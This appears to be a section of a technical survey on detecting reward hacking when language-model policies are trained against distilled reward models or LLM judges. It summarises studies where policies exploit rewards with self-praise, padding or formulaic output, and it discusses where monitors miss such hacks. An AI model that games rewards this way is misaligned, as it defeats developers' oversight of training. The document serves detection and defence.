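*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback with language models, includes an early case of querying the original judge again. Its developers trained reward models on preference labels, optimised policies against them, and measured how often the policies' answers beat those of a fixed reference model. The win rate rose and then fell when people supplied both the labels and the final comparisons, and also when a pool of 13 simulated annotators did so with some labels randomly flipped. It did not fall when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both. *AlpacaFarm* says this leads to the "false conclusion" that developers could optimise for much longer than they really can.

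The GPT-4 labels were much more consistent than the human ones. A held-out GPT-4 label disagreed with the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels, so the reward model probably contained less noise for the policy to exploit. The result may therefore have been accurate about the distillation gap and misleading only as a prediction of what would happen with human labels. When people compared selected policies with the reference model, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50% of the time, up from 44% before training. But that test used a single checkpoint, so it can't show whether people would have seen a later decline that GPT-4 missed.

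### Rubric Dropout, a run with two judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used this kind of procedure with a stronger judge as the reference. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric of about 30 weighted criteria on average. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met. No reward model was distilled from gpt-4o-mini, so the experiment measured the training judge's errors rather than a distillation gap.

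Every 20 steps, two judges graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. One was gpt-4o-mini, and the other was Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, which costs 20 times as much and served as the gold signal. Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while gpt-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. The reward on the training questions averaged 98% over those late steps, so it did not reveal the decline.

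A run on science questions showed the same pattern. The gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

Yang and colleagues also compared individual verdicts. At step 600 of the medical run, gpt-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of criteria and Claude accepted 48.7%. Criteria accepted by gpt-4o-mini alone made up 41.5% of the total, and those accepted by Claude alone made up 2.5%. The difference between those two shares is the 39-point gap in acceptance rates. Yang and colleagues take the imbalance as evidence of systematic over-crediting. Part of it arises because gpt-4o-mini rejected only 12.3% of criteria, which limited how many rejections Claude could reverse. But Claude also reversed a larger share of gpt-4o-mini's acceptances (47%) than of its rejections (20%). In the science run, the figures were 48% and 1%.

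The main argument that these declines were real concerns bias in the gold judge. Write its average score at step t as

gold(t) = value(t) + bias(t)

where value(t) is the true quality of the answers. If the bias is the same at every step, it cancels when one step is subtracted from another, so a 3-point fall in the gold score means a 3-point fall in quality. A fixed bias can move the whole curve up or down but can't bend it. Yang and colleagues therefore do not interpret the size of the gap, only the divergence of the two curves.

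The argument fails if the bias changes with the answers. Quality could then stay level while the gold score fell, for example because Claude penalised a new style more than it deserved. Yang and colleagues admit this exception, which is broad because the known biases of language-model judges, such as a preference for long or self-praising answers, depend on the answer. However, many of these biases would have raised Claude's scores as the answers grew longer and more formulaic, so they would have masked a fall in the gold score rather than caused it.

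The answers also suggest a real decline. Late in training they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run every answer reached the length limit. A shift in Claude's bias probably doesn't explain the 21-point fall in science. The 3-point fall in the medical run is less certain, because the peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements and the result comes from one run.

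To slow the decline, Yang and colleagues omitted a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that meeting a given criterion did not always raise the reward. They graded all answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric and used the full one for evaluation. Dropping about half the criteria raised the late gold score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores changed much less, so most of the benefit came after the peak. The science result is again more convincing, because two training runs of a smaller medical model with the same dropout setting had late gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the gain in medicine.

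### CHERRL, where the start of hacking is known

In an ordinary run nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so nobody can say how promptly a check found it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with CHERRL, a training environment that plants a known error in the reward. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, which gives a clean score. A second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it does not. The policy trains on

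biased score = clean score + α × feature

with α set to 0.5 in the main experiments. The biased score corresponds to the distilled score, and the clean score to the judge's.

CHERRL's gap statistic, G(t), is the average biased score minus the average clean score at step t. Because the clean score appears in both, this simplifies to

G(t) = α × share of outputs with the feature

With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the outputs contain the feature. Any errors in the clean score cancel out, so this gap is less noisy than one between two separately trained models. Hacking should therefore be easier to see in CHERRL than in practice.

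The onset rule combines the gap with a second quantity, M(t). Among outputs with a biased score of at least 0.99, M(t) is the percentage in which a text-matching rule finds the shortcut. Wang and colleagues smoothed both quantities over five steps and looked for the first step at which both had reached their thresholds. They did this for every pairing of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four M(t) thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave twelve candidate steps. The most common candidate is the onset, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it. Requiring both thresholds ensures that the shortcut is also common among the answers with the highest rewards.

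Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases, which favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a rigid format. They tested each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs. It did not develop with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare for the policy to discover in time. A small gap therefore shows only that the policy is not yet exploiting a flaw in the reward, and the reward may still have one.

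How often a developer needs to check depends partly on how fast the shortcut spreads. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, it spread from 20% of outputs at step 93 to 60% at step 111. With checks every 20 steps, it could go from a small minority of outputs to most of them between one check and the next. In the VerInstruct format run, the shortcut took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The twelve threshold pairs put the onset anywhere between steps 301 and 443, so a single onset step is much less informative in such a run.

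The hacking also harmed performance. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean reward, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. With the word bias it scored 44.4, so comparing it only with the starting score would show a gain and hide the 3-point loss relative to clean training.

To test the clean score, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

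### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the onset of reward hacking without seeing the clean score. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent reads logs containing the training step, prompt, output, rubric and visible reward. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how common that shortcut is at several steps, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread. The version in the table ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus.

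Wang and colleagues compared it with two simpler detectors based on the same model. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which could also search the logs and write its own analysis scripts. The other was a fixed monitor that read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and could not compare them across steps.

| Run | Onset and interval | Detection agent | General coding agent | Fixed monitor |
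|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The detection agent's estimates were off by 120 steps in total, against 198 for the general coding agent. The gradual format run accounts for 82 of the 120, though the estimate for that run still fell inside the interval. In the two runs where the agent's estimates fell outside the interval, they were 5 and 6 steps early. The fixed monitor missed three runs entirely, and giving it the visible reward did not help.

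Searching the middle of the run was very important for dating the hacking. In an early trial with a different model, the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct word run. It correctly recognised hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

The agent was better at identifying when the hacking began than at explaining it. In the HealthBench tone run, where the planted bias rewarded warm closing phrases, it placed the onset within the interval but described the shortcut as padding with commentary. A developer who changed the reward based on that description might fix the wrong thing. The comparison also covered only the six runs that contained hacking, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm on runs without hacking.

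## Sampling error, judge noise and the cost of queries

Each measurement of the distillation gap uses a sample of outputs, and the judge may score the same output differently when queried again. Part of any measured change between two checkpoints is therefore due to chance. The size of that part depends mostly on how many outputs the developer pays to have scored.

### How many outputs to judge

Suppose a developer has put both models' scores on the judge's 0–9 scale, and that the difference D − J has a standard deviation of 2 from one output to the next. The standard error of the mean gap over n outputs is then

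standard error = 2 / √n

With 400 outputs, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.10, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 points either side of the gap. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs.

To plan a check, it helps to start from the smallest rise in the gap, δ, that the developer wants to notice. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detecting that rise takes

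n = (2.49 × s / δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference. The constant is the sum of two cut-offs on the normal curve, 1.645 for the false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the chance of detection. With s at 2, a rise of 0.5 points takes about 100 outputs, a rise of 0.3 takes 275, and a rise of 0.1 takes about 2,500. The formula treats the step-0 gap as known exactly. If that gap also came from only 400 outputs, the standard error of the change would be 0.14 instead of 0.10, so a larger sample at step 0 is worth paying for once.

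These figures depend on both models scoring the same outputs. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the correlation between them is 0.68, the paired difference has a standard deviation of 2. If the models scored separate samples, each would need 1,250 outputs to match the precision of 400 paired ones.

Several answers to one prompt also give less information than the same number of answers to different prompts, because gaps on the same prompt tend to be similar. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of c between their gaps, n outputs have an effective sample size of n / (1 + (m − 1)c). For example, if c is 0.3, four answers to each of 100 prompts give about the same precision as 210 independent outputs, rather than 400.

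Rare hacks call for a different calculation. If a hack appears in 1% of outputs, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one case is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A rare hack barely changes the mean gap between the distilled model's scores and the judge's. If a hack appears in 1% of outputs and the distilled model overrates those outputs by 5 points, it adds only 0.05 to the mean gap, and detecting a rise that small takes nearly 10,000 outputs. Developers are much more likely to find such a hack by reading the outputs with the largest gaps.

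### Sampling compared with judging everything

A training run that produces 256 outputs per step produces 6,400 in 25 steps. Judging all of them takes 21 times as many queries as judging a sample of 300 once every 25 steps. It reduces the standard error from 0.115 to 0.025, which makes the estimate 4.6 times as precise.

Over 1,000 steps, the sampled check needs 12,000 queries and the full check needs 256,000. *Who Drifted* put the cost of one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.00156, for about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output. At that price, the sampled check costs about $19 and the full check about $400. The difference grows quickly if the judge writes out its reasoning or costs more per call, as Yang and colleagues' gold judge did.

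### Spending a fixed budget

The distilled model has already scored all 6,400 training outputs, so a developer can use those scores to decide which outputs to send to the judge. Outputs that exploit the distilled model are likely to get high scores from it, which is a reason to oversample the highest-scoring outputs.

For example, the developer could send the judge 150 outputs from the top tenth by distilled score and 150 from the rest. If a hack appears in 1% of all outputs, all of them in the top tenth, the sample will contain about 15 cases, compared with about three in a uniform sample of 300.

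The sample no longer represents the whole batch, so the developer has to weight each part by its true share. Suppose the mean gap is 3.0 in the top tenth and 0.2 in the rest:

mean gap = 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48

The unweighted average of the 300 gaps would be 1.6, more than three times the correct value. Oversampling also makes the overall mean less precise if gaps vary equally in both parts. Here the standard error rises from 0.115 to 0.148, because only 150 queries now cover nine tenths of the outputs. The best way to divide the queries therefore depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the mean or find hacks.

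Prediction-powered inference uses the distilled scores in another way. The method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines cheap scores on many items with trusted scores on a few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains the need for both in the parallel case of human labels and a cheaper judge: the small trusted sample alone gives a noisy average, and the cheap scores alone give a biased one. To estimate the judge's average score on N outputs after querying it on n of them, the developer calculates

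estimated judge mean = (average of D over all N) + (average of J − D over the n judged)

Suppose the distilled model's scores average 7.2 over all 6,400 outputs. On the 300 that the judge also scored, the distilled model averages 7.1 and the judge 6.3, a difference of −0.8. The estimate of the judge's average over all 6,400 outputs is therefore 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4. The judge's average of 6.3 was slightly low because the 300 outputs happened to be slightly worse than the full set, as we can see from their distilled average of 7.1 compared with 7.2 overall.

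With the standard deviations used earlier, 300 judge queries give a standard error of 0.144 using the judge's scores alone and 0.117 using the method. Reaching 0.117 without the method would take about 460 queries. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, 300 queries with the method would be as precise as about 1,500 without it.

Subtracting the estimate from the distilled average gives 7.2 − 6.4 = 0.8, the same gap as in the paired sample. In this basic form, the method measures the gap no better than paired scoring does. But it gives a more precise curve of the judge's score, which makes a decline easier to detect.

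*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much the distilled scores count by multiplying each D in the formula by a factor λ. At λ = 1 this is the estimator above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the judge's scores. The best value is roughly the slope of a line that predicts J from D. In the example the slope is 0.68, and the 300 queries give about the same precision as 540 queries would with the judge alone. If the policy exploits the distilled model until its scores no longer track the judge's, the slope and the saving in queries both fall towards zero.

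Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine this correction with unequal sampling. They divide each judged difference by the probability π of querying that output:

estimated judge mean = average over all N of [D + q × (J − D) / π]

where q is 1 for outputs sent to the judge and 0 for the others. They also work out how often to query when each new output has a cost of its own. If a cheap score costs c and a judge query costs C, the best constant rate is

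π = √( (c / C) × E / (V − E) )

where E is the average squared difference between the two scores and V is the variance of the judge's scores. With E at 4, V at 6.25 and c/C at 1/20, the judge should score about 30% of outputs. Once E exceeds V × C/(C + c), the cheap scores no longer help and the judge should score everything. A constant gap of 1.5 points would add 2.25 to E and cross that limit by itself, so developers should subtract the mean gap from the distilled scores first.

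Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, using a setup that resembles a distilled reward model unusually closely. The expensive rater was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, five for each order of the two responses. The cheap rater was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to predict those verdicts. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the combined method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater needed alone. The settings for that result came from comparisons between other models. When they instead learned the settings from 200 fully judged examples, the improvement was smaller.

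Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 2.1 had been trained against the small Gemma model, whose uncertainty determined which comparisons the method sent to the judge. A policy that does exploit a reward model produces outputs that the model scores highly and may score confidently, so the same rule could direct queries away from the hack. *Who Drifted* tested a related failure, in which quality fell on one topic and the cheap judge overrated the result. One published rule that uses the cheap judge's scores to choose queries detected nothing there.

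*Who Drifted* also found that pooling all topics hid this decline completely, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it at the same budgets. A developer with varied prompts should therefore record the gap by task type, even though each reading will be noisier.

### When the judge disagrees with itself

The calculations so far assume that the judge always gives the same output the same score. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested this by asking two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on that pair. The disagreement was concentrated in certain pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of pairs exceeded 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers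 of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs may be more stable.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduced the rates to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining instability to small computational differences between calls. But the order of the answers also varied between repeats, which may have caused some of the instability.

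*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that temperature mattered far less. The instability score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed near 0.38 on hard pairs and 0.13 on easy ones at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the effect of repeating a comparison separately from the effect of changing the order of the answers. In March and April 2026, they had 17 judges repeat comparisons at temperature 0, with the answers in both orders. The comparisons came from MT-Bench, which contains open-ended conversations, and JudgeBench, which contains harder questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives the share of individual verdicts that matched the judge's majority verdict on repetition, and the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict.

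| Judge | MT-Bench, repeated | MT-Bench, changed by swap | JudgeBench, repeated | JudgeBench, changed by swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 98.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 96.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 12.7% | 93.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 96.9% | 9.9% | 95.0% | 17.3% |

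Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, but its verdicts also changed most often when the answers swapped places. Repeating a query with the answers in the same order would make it look almost perfectly reliable. Norman and colleagues turned off the judges' extended reasoning where they could, so the rates may differ for judges that reason before answering.

An earlier study, *Rating Roulette* (2025), found much less repeatability on MT-Bench. Its most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Settings probably explain part of the difference, since Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. A developer has to measure repeatability with the judge, prompt and settings used in the run.

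### Repeats, swaps and the noise floor

If the developer wants only an average, new outputs are a better use of queries than repeats. With k queries for each of n outputs,

standard error = √( (a² + b²/k) / n )

where a is the standard deviation of the true gaps between outputs and b is the standard deviation of the judge's answers on repetition. Yagubyan's judges had a b of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. If the total standard deviation is 2, judging 400 outputs twice lowers the standard error from 0.100 to 0.098. Judging 800 outputs once lowers it to 0.071.

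Repeated queries are useful when an individual verdict matters. In Yagubyan's data, one query matched the 50-query majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 queries to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 queries were not always enough. Repeats are especially useful for the outputs with the largest gaps, because some of them rank that high only because they received an unusually low judge score. Querying the judge again on these outputs before reading them removes many false leads.

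Averaging repeated queries in one order does not remove the judge's order bias. To address it, Lee and colleagues asked in both orders, which doubles the number of queries. When a developer only needs a win rate, randomizing the order for each pair removes the bias from the average without extra queries, though it adds some noise.

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of movements by a simulated robot arm in both orders, and they discarded every pair on which the verdict changed. The accuracy of the training labels rose from 58.2% to 64.8%. The same filter would distort a measurement of the gap, because it removes the pairs that are hardest to judge. When measuring a win rate, the developer should keep those pairs and count each as half a win.

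The judge's inconsistency also sets a noise floor, a level of disagreement that even a perfect copy would show. Suppose the judge gives its minority verdict 20% of the time on each of a set of pairs. A distilled model that always predicts the majority verdict will disagree with a single judge query 20% of the time, so a developer who observes 20% disagreement has no evidence of a distillation error on those pairs. Two separate judge queries will disagree with each other more often, 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

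The developer can estimate the floor by querying the judge twice on a subset, with the answers in both orders if the judge compares pairs. The floor can rise during training as the policy's answers become more alike in quality, so the estimate needs updating.

### When the provider changes or retires the judge

A judge accessed through an outside company's interface can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models. Only five documented identifiers that let customers stay on a particular version. DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's published evaluations.

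Even a fixed version of the judge can behave differently over time, because the provider can change the system around it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Developers who run a judge with downloadable weights on their own machines avoid these changes, as long as they keep the software and settings the same.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much scores can change between versions of a judge. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest shift among the five version changes was 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study.

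The judge has to rescore more anchors at each check to detect a smaller shift. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Rescoring 20 anchors at each of 40 checks would add 800 queries to a budget of 12,000.

Too few anchor queries can lead to the wrong diagnosis. *Who Drifted* simulated 60 streams in which the judge became harsher and the system under test did not change. When the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth new item, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams. When the judge rescored one of 50 anchors after every twentieth item, the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 streams, because the scores on new outputs triggered an alarm before the anchor scores did.

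The anchors should also cover the kinds of output that appear late in training. Sunkavalli found that on some essay sets the judges scored weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly, so a single correction could not suit every essay. Similarly, a new version of a judge might score normal answers as before but a particular hack differently. Adding a few saved outputs from each checkpoint to the anchor set would help reveal such a change.

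If the judge changes, the safest response is to rescore saved outputs from every earlier checkpoint, including step 0, with the new version. A cheaper option is to estimate the shift from the anchors and subtract it. In Sunkavalli's simulation, correcting with 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. Either approach makes scores comparable across checkpoints again, but the distilled model was trained on the original judge's labels, so part of its gap from the new judge may come from the difference between the two judges.

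A model's retirement date can differ between platforms. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's platform listed it until September 10. A developer who loses access to a judge mid-run may therefore be able to finish the run on another platform, after checking the anchors there.

### Repeated looks

A run of 1,000 steps with a check every 25 steps has 40 checks. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

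1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A developer who stops at the first significant result would then stop most healthy runs.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 40 checks, so each has a false-alarm rate of 0.125%. With 300 outputs per check and a standard deviation of 2, the gap would have to rise by 0.35 points instead of 0.19 to trigger an alarm. This limits the chance of any false alarm during the run to 5%, but it requires the developer to fix the number of checks in advance. It also treats each check separately, so a small rise that persists for ten checks might never cross the threshold.

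Sequential tests solve both problems by accumulating evidence. The kind in *Who Drifted* works like a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the average gap is still at or below an acceptable level. After each judged output,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(x − m)]

where x is the gap rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, m is the highest acceptable average on that scale, and λ is the size of the bet. With m at 0.5 and λ at 1, an output with x at 0.7 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and one with x at 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. The developer must choose λ before seeing the next output and keep it small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

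If the average gap is acceptable, the wealth does not grow on average. Jean Ville's 1939 theorem then guarantees that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the wealth after every output and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The guarantee does not require normally distributed scores or a planned stopping point. But m has to allow for the widening of the gap that noise alone would cause, or the test will eventually detect that widening instead of reward hacking.

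If the gap stays 0.3 points above the acceptable level, with a standard deviation of 2, a well-chosen bet reaches 20 after roughly 270 outputs. A single planned test needs about as many outputs for a good chance of detecting the same rise. In practice, the betting test takes longer because the developer has to learn a good value for λ from earlier outputs.

*Who Drifted* compared two ways of monitoring a judge's scores on anchors, a betting test and the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on a moving window of recent scores. On one dataset, the repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. The betting test detected a real change of Gemini version in 97% of runs, but the median delay was 498 items, or about 100 anchor queries.

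### The best checkpoint's score

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest judge score creates a related error. That checkpoint is probably one of the better ones, but its score is also likely to be inflated by a lucky sample. Suppose all 40 checkpoints are equally good and the developer judges 300 outputs from each, giving each mean score a standard error of 0.144. The highest of 40 independent scores will on average be 2.16 standard errors, or about 0.31 points, above the true score.

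This also exaggerates any later decline, because scores after the apparent peak will tend to be lower than the peak even if quality never changes. Comparing runs over a fixed window of late steps, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

To get an unbiased score, the developer has to choose the checkpoint first and then measure it again on new outputs. These should preferably come from new prompts, because a checkpoint can score highest by suiting the particular prompts in the monitoring set. If the developer remeasures the top three checkpoints and picks the one with the best new score, a smaller selection bias returns. With the same sample size, the highest score among three equally good checkpoints will be 0.12 points too high on average, so the chosen checkpoint's final score needs another set of outputs.

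## Stopping, relabelling or using the judge as the reward

When re-querying the judge shows that the policy is exploiting the distilled reward model, a developer can stop training, retrain the reward model on the judge's labels for new outputs, or drop the reward model and train the policy directly on the judge's scores. These options differ in how much the judge influences the policy, which affects how useful its later scores are for detecting reward hacking.

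### Stopping or going back

The response that takes the fewest resources is to end the run and keep the checkpoint with the highest judge score, after remeasuring that score on new outputs. The judge's score is a better stopping signal than the gap, because noise can widen the gap while quality is still improving.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much stopping achieves by itself. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A larger Claude model stood in for a human expert, so it corresponds to the judge. The reward came from a weaker grader, which was the policy's starting model with a grading prompt.

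Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which Ye and Benton took as the achievable gain. They then trained against the weaker grader, had the expert score outputs every 50 to 100 steps, and went back one checkpoint when the expert's score fell. Stopping this way prevented further damage but recovered only 8% of the achievable gain for stories and 39% for plans. Quality also began to fall at different steps in different runs, so a developer can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run.

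Stopping early matters because an overoptimised policy is hard to repair. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared three starting points for training after a reward model update: the original policy, the latest policy, and a mixture of earlier and later weights. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had made the outputs less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer better outputs to reward. Mixing the weights improved the average but did not repair the most overoptimised runs.

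Restarting from the original policy discards everything the policy has learned. A developer who has checked the judge's score regularly could instead restart from a checkpoint saved before that score peaked, though that experiment did not test this option. Either way, the policy will probably find the same exploit again unless the reward changes.

Using the judge to decide when to stop training has little effect on the value of later checks. Choosing one of 40 checkpoints passes at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information from the judge to the final policy, whereas 10,000 hard preference labels can pass up to 10,000 bits.

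### Relabelling in rounds

To keep improving the policy, the developer can sample its current outputs, have the judge label them, retrain the distilled model and resume training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* did this for four rounds, and in each round a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. Retraining on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample.

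In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had diverged more than about 200 nats from the original policy. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive at high divergence by the fourth round. The gap between distilled and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every design. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the remaining overoptimization came from the gap between the distilled model and the gold model.

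Ye and Benton tested two ways of updating the grader. In the first, they rewrote its prompt, for example by adding a rubric based on the expert's feedback. After every 50 training steps, they collected 100 fresh expert scores and updated the prompt if the average had dropped by more than one standard deviation. In the second, they fine-tuned the grader at fixed intervals to reproduce the expert's written assessments and scores. The table shows the share of the achievable gain that each method recovered.

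| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged grader, stopped on the expert's score | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric updated in rounds | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 initial labels and 1,500 per round | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, more labels | 100% | 100% |

"More labels" means 20,000 at the start and 10,000 per round for stories, and 6,000 at the start and 3,000 per round for plans. Updating the rubric a second or third time added little. Ye and Benton suggest that a grader becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against it. The fine-tuned graders did well without a policy restart, so continuing from the latest checkpoint can work if the reward model stays accurate enough to prevent severe overoptimization.

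A grader that learned only the expert's numerical scores did much worse, although it had as many labels as the best story grader. Each update restored its agreement with the expert on current outputs, but the agreement soon disappeared, and the policy overoptimised against the grader within 200 steps. Ordinary distilled reward models may fail in the same way, because they also learn a score without the judge's reasoning. However, the result comes from one task, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

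The same work gives a way to estimate whether an updated reward model will help before training on it. Let A be an output's distilled score minus the average distilled score for its prompt. If a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to A, then

change in the average judge score ≈ η × average of (J × A)

where J is the judge's score and η is the size of the step. For example, if three answers have distilled scores of 1, 2 and 3, their values of A are −1, 0 and 1. With judge scores of 4, 6 and 5, the average product is (−4 + 0 + 5) / 3, or about 0.33, so the judge's score should rise. With judge scores of 6, 5 and 4 it is −0.67, and the score should fall. The sign depends on whether the two scores are positively correlated among answers to the same prompt.

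This estimate applies only to the next small step. In Ye and Benton's later rounds, the expert's score sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation well also took on the order of 1,000 judged outputs, far more than the 100 they used to decide whether to stop.

Ye and Benton found that choosing the outputs where the two models disagree most as examples for the grader's prompt worked no better than choosing at random. They did not test this way of selecting data for fine-tuning.

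Other experiments show that retraining can fail or wear off. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), policies trained for clinical counselling and creative writing picked up patterns that the reward model favoured, until most responses contained them. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not prevent reward hacking, and it barely changed accuracy on the test set, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Adding explicit penalties for such patterns, and updating the penalties during training, allowed longer training and produced better responses. But the method can find a pattern only after it has appeared in the policy's outputs.

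*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) added a learned correction to faulty reward functions in two simulated tasks. When policies were trained for longer than it took to learn the correction, performance improved in a pandemic task but worsened in a glucose-monitoring task. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for only as many steps as were used to learn the correction.

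### Adjusting the check after retraining

A retrained reward model has its own scale, so the old constants for standardising distilled scores no longer apply. The developer has to score the saved outputs from step 0 with the new model and recalculate the mean and standard deviation of its scores. The judge's constants stay the same.

The developer should also restart any sequential test, because its evidence concerns the old reward model. If the developer runs a new betting test in each of four rounds and raises an alarm whenever the wealth reaches 20, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 20%. Raising the threshold to 80 keeps that chance at or below 5%.

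The developer can use new labels first to measure how much the old model's scores differ from them, and then to retrain the model. Testing the new model on the same labels would overstate its accuracy, because it has learned from them. Of 1,500 new labels, the developer might train on 1,200 and keep 300 for testing. The two sets should come from different prompts.

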